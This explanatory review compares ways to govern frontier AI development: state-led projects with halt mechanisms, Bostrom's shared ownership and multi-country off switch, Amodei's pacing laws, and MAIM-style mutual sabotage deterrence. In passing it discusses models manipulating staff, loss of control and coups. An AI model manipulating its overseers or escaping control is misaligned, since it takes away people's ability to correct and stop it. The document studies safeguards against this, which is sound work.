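Aschenbrenner expects the laboratories to merge "voluntarily" under government pressure. They might work under defence contracts, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would provide much of the money, and Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's senior officials. He does not want to repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which even the vice-president did not know about. Once the most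 dangerous period was over, the companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it used what it learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner.

Harris and Harris think the Department of Energy would probably have to oversee the work, because it has experience with supercomputers, large infrastructure and nuclear security. But most of the specialists they asked, including some inside the government, doubted that officials could run frontier research day to day. The companies would therefore continue to do the research, and the government would supervise them closely on security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

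Money is another reason to keep the companies involved. In early 2025, analysts expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure that year, equal to almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. Harris and Harris propose that private investors pay for most of the work and receive profits from any models the project can safely sell. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

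Harris and Harris model the project's chain of command on the one for nuclear weapons. Several leaders with different responsibilities would have to approve a major decision, while junior officials could take some narrow and urgent ones. If a model became very good at persuasion, nobody could talk to it alone. Researchers would report directly to the overseers, because some laboratories currently use their policy teams to filter what the government hears. Harris and Harris have less faith in existing institutions than Aschenbrenner does. They warn that the constitution's checks were not designed for this much power, and that the project must have new ones in place before it needs them.

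### The power to stop

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a government should start such a project. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance about how to make one less dangerous. Her proposals would let people at almost every level stop the work.

Any member of the technical staff who suspected imminent danger could halt a training run, as a worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line. They would contact one designated colleague, who would carry out the halt and would stay away from the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse limits how long a junior employee can stop work alone because a spy could misuse this power. The president could also order a halt,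 but only through the same colleague, because the data centre would have no outside connection.

The project would also pause at planned checkpoints. These might come before and after the main training run, before staff use the model, and before it gains access to new systems or data. At each one, the researchers would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. Nuclear regulators already demand something similar from reactor designers, who must show that they expect a large-scale core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

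A civilian board of technical experts would judge the safety case, and the project could continue only if a supermajority agreed. Congress would make the board's decisions binding. By contrast, the four physicists who advised the committee that considered how to use the atom bomb in 1945 were not full members, and nobody had to follow their advice. Hastings-Woodhouse would give the board power only over technical safety. Elected leaders and their officials would still decide what to do with the AI.

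A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people who wanted to continue would not be measuring the danger. Another group would plan for crises such as stolen weights or an attempted coup inside the project. The project would also limit how much AI could speed up its research, because if the work went 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it.

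Stopping permanently also has to remain possible. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government laboratory to develop ways to check whether other countries are obeying limits on AI. If alignment proved too difficult, the United States could then try to negotiate a halt instead of choosing between racing and giving up.

These rules would probably stop the project for long periods, because researchers do not yet know how to write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that delay, but a Congress that had funded the project to beat China might not. Unlike separate companies, a merged project could at least stop without being overtaken by a less careful American competitor.

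### The Manhattan Project comparison

Rebecca Gibbons, who studies nuclear weapons policy, thinks that comparing AI to the atomic bomb is misguiding AI policy. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, September 2026) examines how the United States controls its nuclear weapons. The president alone can order a launch, from anywhere in the world. Most Americans are uncomfortable with that, and some members of Congress have proposed limits. Gibbons finds the comparison helpful to the extent that it shows the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. That danger is a problem for proposals to use nuclear command as a model for curbing the power of chief executives.

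Gibbons also writes that an AI model may do its damage after a company releases it, when strangers use it to attack computer systems or develop biological weapons. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release, and they kill people when a leader uses them.

Supporters of a state-led project would probably reply that voters can at least remove a president, and that Harris and Harris already want several people to approve major decisions. They could also say that the risk of misuse by strangers is a good reason for the state to restrict access to the strongest models. But their plans include selling some models later, partly to repay investors, so they would eventually face the same risk.

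An article on the national security site Lawfare argues that AGI is a general-purpose technology, not a "wonder weapon", and that its value depends on how widely a country uses it. Shulman and Armstrong had already answered part of this objection by arguing that AI matters because it speeds up the invention of other things, including weapons. Still, a government will find it much harder to restrict access to a technology that people throughout the economy want to use than to a bomb.

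Money may make an AI project harder to stop than the Manhattan Project was. The economic historian Adam Tooze argues that greed, risky debt and financial engineering drive today's AI race. In *Against historic normalization*, he repeats a colleague's observation that cancelling the bomb would not have caused a stock market crash. The funding plan from Harris and Harris would bring some of this financial pressure into the state's own project, because every pause would cost the project's investors money. A government can absorb losses that would ruin a company, but it would still have a strong motive to believe that the next model was safe.

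The Manhattan Project's record on secrecy is not very encouraging either. It leaked despite military security, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the Americans. Supporters of a single state-led project could say that four years would be an enormous lead in AI and that a start-up would leak far more. But Soviet spies stole only information, and their country still had to produce the material for a bomb, whereas someone who steals a finished AI model needs only enough chips to run it.

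The project's scientists also misjudged their rivals. Many joined because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several later said exaggerated estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the work less cautious than it should have been. An opinion piece on the news site Common Dreams adds that wartime secrecy suppressed dissent.

Supporters can answer that China is a real competitor. In January 2025, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's best public model on many tests. Hastings-Woodhouse replies that this result was predictable from existing trends, and that Western observers have often overestimated Chinese progress. She would separate the people who track foreign AI from those who build AI domestically, so that nobody could exaggerate the threat to justify going faster.

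The comparison between AI and the bomb works best for their physical inputs. An article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2024) finds the two more different than alike, but notes that both need finite physical resources. A government that controls advanced chips could therefore prevent private groups from competing with its own project. It could also set conditions for several private developers. The article favours rules for companies, such as compulsory risk assessments, over an attempt to lock down AI development.

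## The case for many companies under the law

Governments already control some dangerous industries without owning them. Private shareholders own Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, but the US government is the main buyer of their weapons. It decides which employees may see secret work, limits what the companies can share with foreigners, and sends officials into their factories to check production. Supporters of private AI development would treat AI companies in roughly the same way. The companies would build the models, and governments would regulate them, buy what they needed and tax the profits.

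The best reason for this arrangement is that it divides power. A government that owned the laboratories would control the strongest AI as well as the army and the police. If companies keep the AI, a president who wants to misuse it needs their cooperation, and a chief executive who wants to seize power has to overcome the government. Power stays divided only as long as the companies and the government can each refuse the other's demands.

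### Open Global Investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that people and governments worldwide should be able to own shares in the companies that build AGI. His proposal is for the years before full superintelligence, and he thinks the present system is already fairly close to it. When he wrote, in mid-2025, anyone with a brokerage account could buy shares in Alphabet or Meta, but OpenAI and Anthropic were still private. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public.

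Bostrom's model works with one company or several, and he doesn't say which is better. In the single-company version, the government might help the chosen firm buy its competitors, or make it harder for them to get chips. The version with several companies leaves out these measures.

Shares could carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's example, anyone in the world can buy shares with one vote each. Only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI can buy shares with 10 or 1,000 votes, and the company might reserve some of the shares with the most votes for its founders. Rival powers such as China could invest too, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. Pension funds, charities and governments could hold shares on behalf of people too poor to buy their own.

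The host government, probably the United States, would keep most of its ordinary powers. It could ban an unsafe product, stop the development of more advanced models until they met safety standards, and insist on vetting staff to keep out spies. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares.

Investors might not believe that promise, because an AI company with enormous profits and few employees would be a tempting target. Bostrom therefore suggests putting some data centres abroad, where the company's host government could not easily seize them. He also describes a shared off switch. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would run only if enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six countries,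 but no fewer, could shut the data centres down by withholding their messages. A government that already had engineers inside a data centre might be able to bypass the switch.

Bostrom relies more on self-interest. If rich and influential people in many countries owned part of the company, they would lose money if someone confiscated or sabotaged it. Foreign governments would also have a peaceful way to share in the profits. Bostrom admits that this would not at present make America's rivals give up their own projects, though it might make them less desperate to win.

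### Who would own and control it

Bostrom argues that his model would be fairer to the world than an American national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population. If they alone owned a project, in equal shares, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for existing stock ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal. Taxes on the profits would spread the money further.

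This comparison works better for money than for control. If the founders held 1 per cent of the company in shares with 1,000 votes each, and everyone else held shares with one vote, the founders would have about 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom's numbers are only illustrations, and he would like voting rights to be widely spread, but founders often want to keep control. An American with no savings would also have some say in a national project through elections, but none at a shareholders' meeting.

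An international project could include more people. Bostrom considers one modelled on CERN and run jointly by many governments. Other countries would probably prefer it to an American project, but it would need a lot of public money and might take years to set up. It would also be hard to keep spies out of a laboratory that hired staff from all over the world.

Bostrom finds a closer match in Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a global satellite network and whose members invested money, earned a return and voted roughly in proportion to their stakes. Some countries might still prefer an AI version of Intelsat to Bostrom's model, because it would seem more legitimate and the United States would not collect most of the tax. Bostrom answers that companies already exist, investors will pay for them, and courts have long experience of protecting property. But none of these arrangements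 would be enough to prevent competition. The Soviet Union and its allies responded to Intelsat by building Intersputnik.

Bostrom also concedes that ordinary regulation would be too slow for a fast takeoff. Company leaders would have to use their judgement, like commanders in a battle, and the government might need its own representatives inside the company or even a formal partnership with it. This arrangement would look a lot like the joint venture Aschenbrenner expects, except that foreigners could own part of it.

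### AI as an ingredient

Aschenbrenner expects governments to take over AI because it is becoming extremely powerful, is developing quickly and will be essential to armed forces. All of this was once true of electricity. Every tank and missile needs electricity, at least to be made, but no government moved its electrical engineers into a secret project. Some European countries did nationalise their power companies after the Second World War, though not to keep electricity from their enemies. Steel, computers and the internet also became essential to armies, which mostly buy them from private suppliers.

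Governments can do this because they only have to protect the last few steps of production. A foreign power with plenty of electricity and jet engines cannot build a B-2 bomber without the right blueprints and engineers. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state controls nearly the whole process. If AI becomes an input to thousands of products, an army can buy the same model as everyone else, combine it with secret data, plans and equipment, and guard only what it has added.

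The argument depends on how much work remains after a model leaves the laboratory. In 2024 a lot remained. GPT-4 could solve about 2 per cent of the problems in a well-known test of software engineering, while Devin, a system that gives a model extra tools and instructions, solved about 14 per cent. Companies now train models to do much of this work without such a system. In April 2026 Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release, so at least some of the danger was already in the model before any army had added to it.

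Models are also much easier to steal than power stations, because a spy only has to copy the weights. So a government has good reason to guard the laboratories as well as its own military software. But it could guard them through security rules and contracts, as it does with Lockheed Martin. The comparison with electricity therefore still gives a fair reason to doubt that nationalisation is inevitable.

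### Markets and institutions

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, opposes any government ownership of AI in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government should own half of each large AI company, and officials in the Trump administration had reportedly discussed taking shares or a portion of the profits. Thierer calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and these smaller stakes "soft". (Other writers use "soft nationalisation" for growing control through rules, contracts and orders, without ownership.)

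Thierer argues mainly that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, and that companies find out by competing. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which firms deserved support and which technical approaches to pursue. He thinks this would slow innovation and threaten free speech. He would deal with the problems of AI through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

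This familiar argument for markets is persuasive for most uses of AI, but less so for an intelligence explosion, where faster innovation may be the problem. Thierer would presumably also object to the part of Bostrom's plan that encourages governments to buy shares.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a different reason to think that law can cope. They expect AI to transform society and keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence, partly because AI does much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. They want governments to reform institutions and think people have neglected making society more resilient to harm from AI.

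If they are right, legislators have more time than Aschenbrenner thinks. Hospitals and courts may well take years to reorganise around AI. But an AI laboratory is a single organisation that understands the technology and has strong reasons to adapt quickly. Its research could speed up greatly while the rest of the economy changed slowly, and regulators might see little sign of this from outside.

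### The laws that Amodei wants

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws governing work inside the laboratories. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the model, and independent evaluators would work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block the model's release, or stop its training and internal use, if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

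Amodei also wants to limit how quickly AI can be used to improve AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) approves of Amodei's proposal to let individual states pass stricter laws in most areas. Under the proposal, companies would also remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they had followed every rule. Mowshowitz thinks liability is vital but not enough on its own. A company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs much more than the company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one.

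### Anthropic's delay

Amodei believes that companies can also improve one another's behaviour without a law, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but points out that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

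In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and protect the model's weights. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

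The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, thinks the delay will barely change when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median estimate of two to three days, although he suspects that the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so its staff can keep finding better methods.

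Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities for the first 14 days after training. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland is more positive about the wait, partly because it gives the company practice.

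*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how longer waiting periods would affect the arrival of artificial superintelligence (ASI). The delay is modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes limiting how much of its compute a company can spend on making AI more capable. The company could use the rest to serve customers or study safety, and auditors would check the figures.

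| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months to fully automated AI research | Lifland |
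| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 per cent cap on compute for capabilities research | About a year to an intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland's estimates and those of Gould and Bostock come from the same group's modelling, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation. The number of days also doesn't measure how well a company uses them. Six weeks might be well worthwhile if Anthropic used them to close a gap through which a spy could have stolen its next model. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two. Of the measures in the table, only the cap on compute comes close to that.

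*AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors may have welcomed the company's caution, or they may have thought the delay would cost it almost nothing.

### OpenAI's proposal and how to measure it

On the same day, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that competition drives progress and helps prevent any one organisation from gaining too much power. But they also want companies to show they have good enough safeguards before their models pass each new level of ability. The education technology researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

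A limit needs a measure, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining. Lower perplexity means better predictions. For each fragment, testers record the probability *p* that the model gave to the correct fragment. The average of −ln *p* is the model's loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely options.

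According to OpenAI figures reported in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of about 2.7), and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1). Under Pachocki's plan, companies would agree not to pass a certain score until they could monitor their models' behaviour well enough.

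Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own losses and offered to work on shared measures, but he thinks loss alone would make a poor limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code by rewarding good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. If companies could not improve pretraining further, they might do more reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan warns could be more dangerous.

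Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because each company tests its models on its own private code to be sure that they haven't seen the answers in training. Some code is easier to predict, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI does not mean the same as 0.8 at Anthropic. A company could also choose a test that made its models look less capable. Kaplan's objections are about the measure, and both companies now say they want some kind of limit. Shared tests run by outsiders would help, provided the companies gave them enough access.

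So far the companies have shown outsiders only part of what outsiders would need to see. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company measures the share of its research done by AI, its oversight of AI agents and its use of compute. Anthropic has also started working with evaluators inside the company. But when METR, which assesses the risks of AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said that the information could help other AI developers. Competition therefore gives companies a reason to withhold information that the public would need to trust them.

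The public also can't easily tell whether an announced pause changes a company's plans. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have moved its compute to later stages of training anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in September 2026 that one-off slowdowns were not enough. He wanted all the leading companies to keep to a pace outsiders could predict and check.

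### Rivals and spies

Many critics think voluntary restraint will fail even if the companies are sincere, because a rival can still overtake a cautious laboratory and a spy can still steal its model weights. Bostrom accepts that a leading company is less able to be cautious when others are close behind.

Amodei argues that the law should slow every American company at once, so that none of them loses by being careful. A government could also improve security without buying shares in the companies, by vetting employees and requiring stronger protection for model weights. That will probably take much longer than six weeks, judging by the estimate of at least 18 months that Harris and Harris heard.

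An American law would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He would restrict China's access to chips while seeking its cooperation on safety, and he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But he says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Unless chip controls lengthened that lead, the year that Larsen and Dean hope to gain could use up all of it.

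Lifland expects making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, so he doubts the United States can do it alone. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would resume research at the slowest pace that would keep the United States from losing the race.

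## The case for states restraining one another, by threat or by treaty

Lifland would try to negotiate with China before settling for a slower race. Other writers make mutual restraint their whole plan. They think no state should run an intelligence explosion alone, whether through its own project or through companies under its laws, because every other country would be at the mercy of that state or of an AI it had failed to control. Some would hold states back by threatening sabotage, and others by a treaty with inspectors.

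### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that states would make such threats anyway. If the United States were close to building superintelligence, Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to wreck the project before it succeeded. The Americans could dominate China if they kept control of the AI, and if they lost control, it might destroy both countries. American leaders would have the same reason to wreck a Chinese project.

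The three called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. A state that detected a dangerous project might begin by secretly spoiling a training run. If the project continued, the state could escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres and power supplies, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the other side a chance to stop. Ideally nobody would take even the first step, because every government would know what might follow and keep its own developers away from the most dangerous work.

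Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that MAIM is both a forecast that states will behave this way and advice on how to make the standoff more stable. The advice is for states to explain what would provoke them, talk regularly, allow inspections, and avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that nobody could sabotage them. Aschenbrenner and the Gladstone investigators recommend nearly the opposite, making American AI as hard as possible to attack or spy on. A supporter of MAIM might see this as preparation for a bid to dominate the world.

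Four conditions have to hold before the threat can restrain anyone:

- Rivals can see a dangerous project in time.
- Both sides know roughly what would provoke an attack.
- Sabotage sets the project back far enough to matter.
- A limited attack does not grow into a war.

### Warning signs and red lines

Hendrycks's main red line is fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point. A rival would therefore have time to notice and respond.

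David Abecassis disagrees in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He thinks that by the time a country has automated AI research, it is almost too late to react. The line is also blurred because developers hand their research over to AI gradually, so a state could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Later events support him. Claude took over most of Anthropic's coding gradually, and it would be hard to say when a foreign government should have objected.

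Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. A model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, and new tools may improve it further. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance, mostly through spies. Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to admit inspectors. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs inspectors to know when to carry out its threat, but it needs a believable threat to get the inspectors in. It could threaten ordinary data centres or other targets instead, but that would look like blackmail.

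Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast MAIM with the nuclear standoff. Everyone recognises a nuclear attack, can see the missiles coming and knows who launched them. An AI project may be partly hidden, and even a visible one may be hard to interpret. It also would not always be clear who had carried out an attack with AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison with MAD is wrong because MAD depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on stopping a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. A state can fear sabotage without knowing who would be responsible. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on essential infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said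 how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid.

Vague threats can work, but the power grid is an easier case than AI research. A national blackout is a single event, and any government that caused one would know it had done something extreme. A government whose companies were gradually automating their research might honestly think they were still doing ordinary product development. Hendrycks and Khoja expect continual talks to reduce such misunderstandings. If talks failed, the first small attacks would show what was off limits.

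MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or the data centres that house large numbers of them. Other countries can monitor these more easily than they can measure a model's abilities. But the threat would then prevent advanced AI development altogether and delay some of its benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that automated research may be too late a warning sign, and think inspections could make earlier ones workable.

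### What sabotage could achieve

A single data centre can be quite easy to disable, as the Gladstone investigators found, and repairs could take six months or more. Hendrycks and Khoja say the biggest data centres are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. A powerful state could also interrupt the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

Stopping all of a country's advanced AI work would be much harder. Developers watch a model's performance closely as it trains and keep earlier copies, so after a cyberattack they can go back to the last good copy. According to MIRI, even Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed some of Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI chips belong to several companies and sit in different kinds of data centre, and their operators could turn off the power before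 a worm reached every chip. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, of the think tank RAND, says a full attack would have to hit hundreds of targets. He thinks neither the United States nor China could do this on the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

Abecassis has also watched people act out an AI race in tabletop exercises. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, but both carried on at a slower pace. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even military strikes stopped AI development. He admits this is a small sample. The games also relied on someone's guess about how well real attacks would work, so they are better evidence about how people respond to sabotage than about how much damage it does.

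If sabotage causes only delay, a government that expects to win control of the world may put up with it. A related objection, from researchers at RAND, is that a state loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers a successful attack. It may as well continue and hope that the attack fails or never comes.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Such a state would have to spend money and effort protecting its data centres, leaving less for research. It might also avoid automated research if that was the activity most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored every warning, other countries would know it was determined to dominate them.

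The value of a delay depends on the size of the lead. If one country is six months ahead, an attack that takes six months to repair could erase its advantage, provided its rival keeps working. But if both countries attack each other, as the players in the exercises did, the leader may stay ahead while both slow down. That might still appeal to someone who mainly wants more time for safety research, though constant attacks on laboratories would also make that research harder.

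### Escalation and preventive war

The United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that China might be too afraid of retaliation to carry out a MAIM attack, even if it also feared American superintelligence. American leaders might expect this and treat a Chinese threat as a bluff. They could also resist MAIM by hardening their data centres, hiding their progress and promising massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney call that strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than a standoff without agreed rules.

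Mazarr thinks MAIM would make both sides nearly paranoid about each other's research and ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might be able to block the attack, so the leading state would have a reason to rush the last stage of its research, and its rival would have a reason to strike early.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race to superintelligence itself. They argue that without MAIM, a frightened government might skip the small warnings and go straight to war. This is a good reason to discuss red lines and agree on gradual steps, but a weaker one for making public threats, because a leader who has promised to attack may find it humiliating to back down when the evidence is uncertain.

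RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025) examines when a state would use force to stop the balance of power from shifting against it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists the main considerations in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2025). A government would consider how large and sudden the shift was likely to be, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether conflict with the rival was coming anyway. An attack becomes more likely if leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and a lasting military advantage to whoever has it first.

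*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds that war is unlikely overall, but that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from getting one. The leading country may therefore be more likely to attack than a country that is falling behind, which is the main worry of MAIM's supporters. Clark notes that advisers who explain how powerful AI could become may help leaders prepare for it, but may also make leaders who believe them more willing to attack.

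Leaders' beliefs about AI could matter more than its actual capabilities. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even AGI would not let a country safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, because the attacker could never rehearse the operation under real conditions and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its command systems off outside networks. If Fearon is right, a country that falls behind in AI can still protect itself and has much less reason to start a war. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that a government may attack because it fears a disarming strike, even if one is impossible.

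Delaney roughly estimates the chance that MAIM will hold the United States back. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone has superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that America will back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that each step can seem fairly plausible even when the whole sequence is unlikely.

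Mazarr would replace the threats with public promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Each country would try to keep up in AI and to learn as much as possible about the other's progress. Both would also protect power grids, computer networks and other essential systems, so that neither had to fear a sudden defeat. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down.

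This approach suits the future Mazarr expects, in which superintelligence arrives in many small steps and at different times in different fields. He wrote in early 2026 that neither government seemed to expect a sudden moment of defeat. If an intelligence explosion instead gave one country an enormous advantage within months, stronger power grids would help but would not stop that country from continuing.

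### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against an American race to superintelligence from its supporters' own beliefs. Supporters think that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. The paper doesn't try to prove either belief, but argues that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous for the country that does it.

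The first danger is war. If an American project would make China's nuclear weapons useless, China has a reason to attack it, perhaps in a limited way that it hopes will not bring a nuclear response. The United States could avoid this danger if China had not realised what superintelligence could do, but then there would be less reason to race against China. The United States could also try to keep the project secret, which would be hard with such a large project. Or China might not attack because it thought it could win the race. The race would then be very close, and the United States would not have the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wants to use for safety work.

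Better security would not solve the problem. It could stop Chinese spies from stealing the technology and ending America's lead, but China may then decide that an attack is its only remaining way to avoid defeat.

The second danger is that nobody controls the result. An AI that could defeat every army would be the worst possible system to lose control of. Katzke and Futerman argue that losing control would also be more likely, because a decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve extremely fast. If it improved slowly, other countries could keep up or intervene. But fast improvement would leave researchers little time to check whether their safety methods still worked, and competition would push them to spend that time making the AI more capable.

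The third danger is tyranny at home. The few people in charge of an AI that could overpower China could also use it to overpower Congress. A race would also force them to build it quickly and in secret, before the country had decided how to restrain them. Hastings-Woodhouse and the Gladstone investigators propose safeguards against this, but these take time, and a country in a close race would be reluctant to slow down for them.

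This argument works best against someone who holds both beliefs firmly. Many supporters of American AI expect a large advantage rather than total dominance. If they are right, China would have less reason to go to war and researchers might have more time, but the United States would also have less reason to race. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can maintain a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. But companies use the same data centres and much of the same research for both, so a foreign government may not be able to tell which goal they are pursuing.

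### When holding back makes sense

Supporters of racing often reply that restraint would be best for everyone but is too risky for any one country. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they both held back. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each player prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate it with the following payoffs, listed first for the United States and then for China.

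| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

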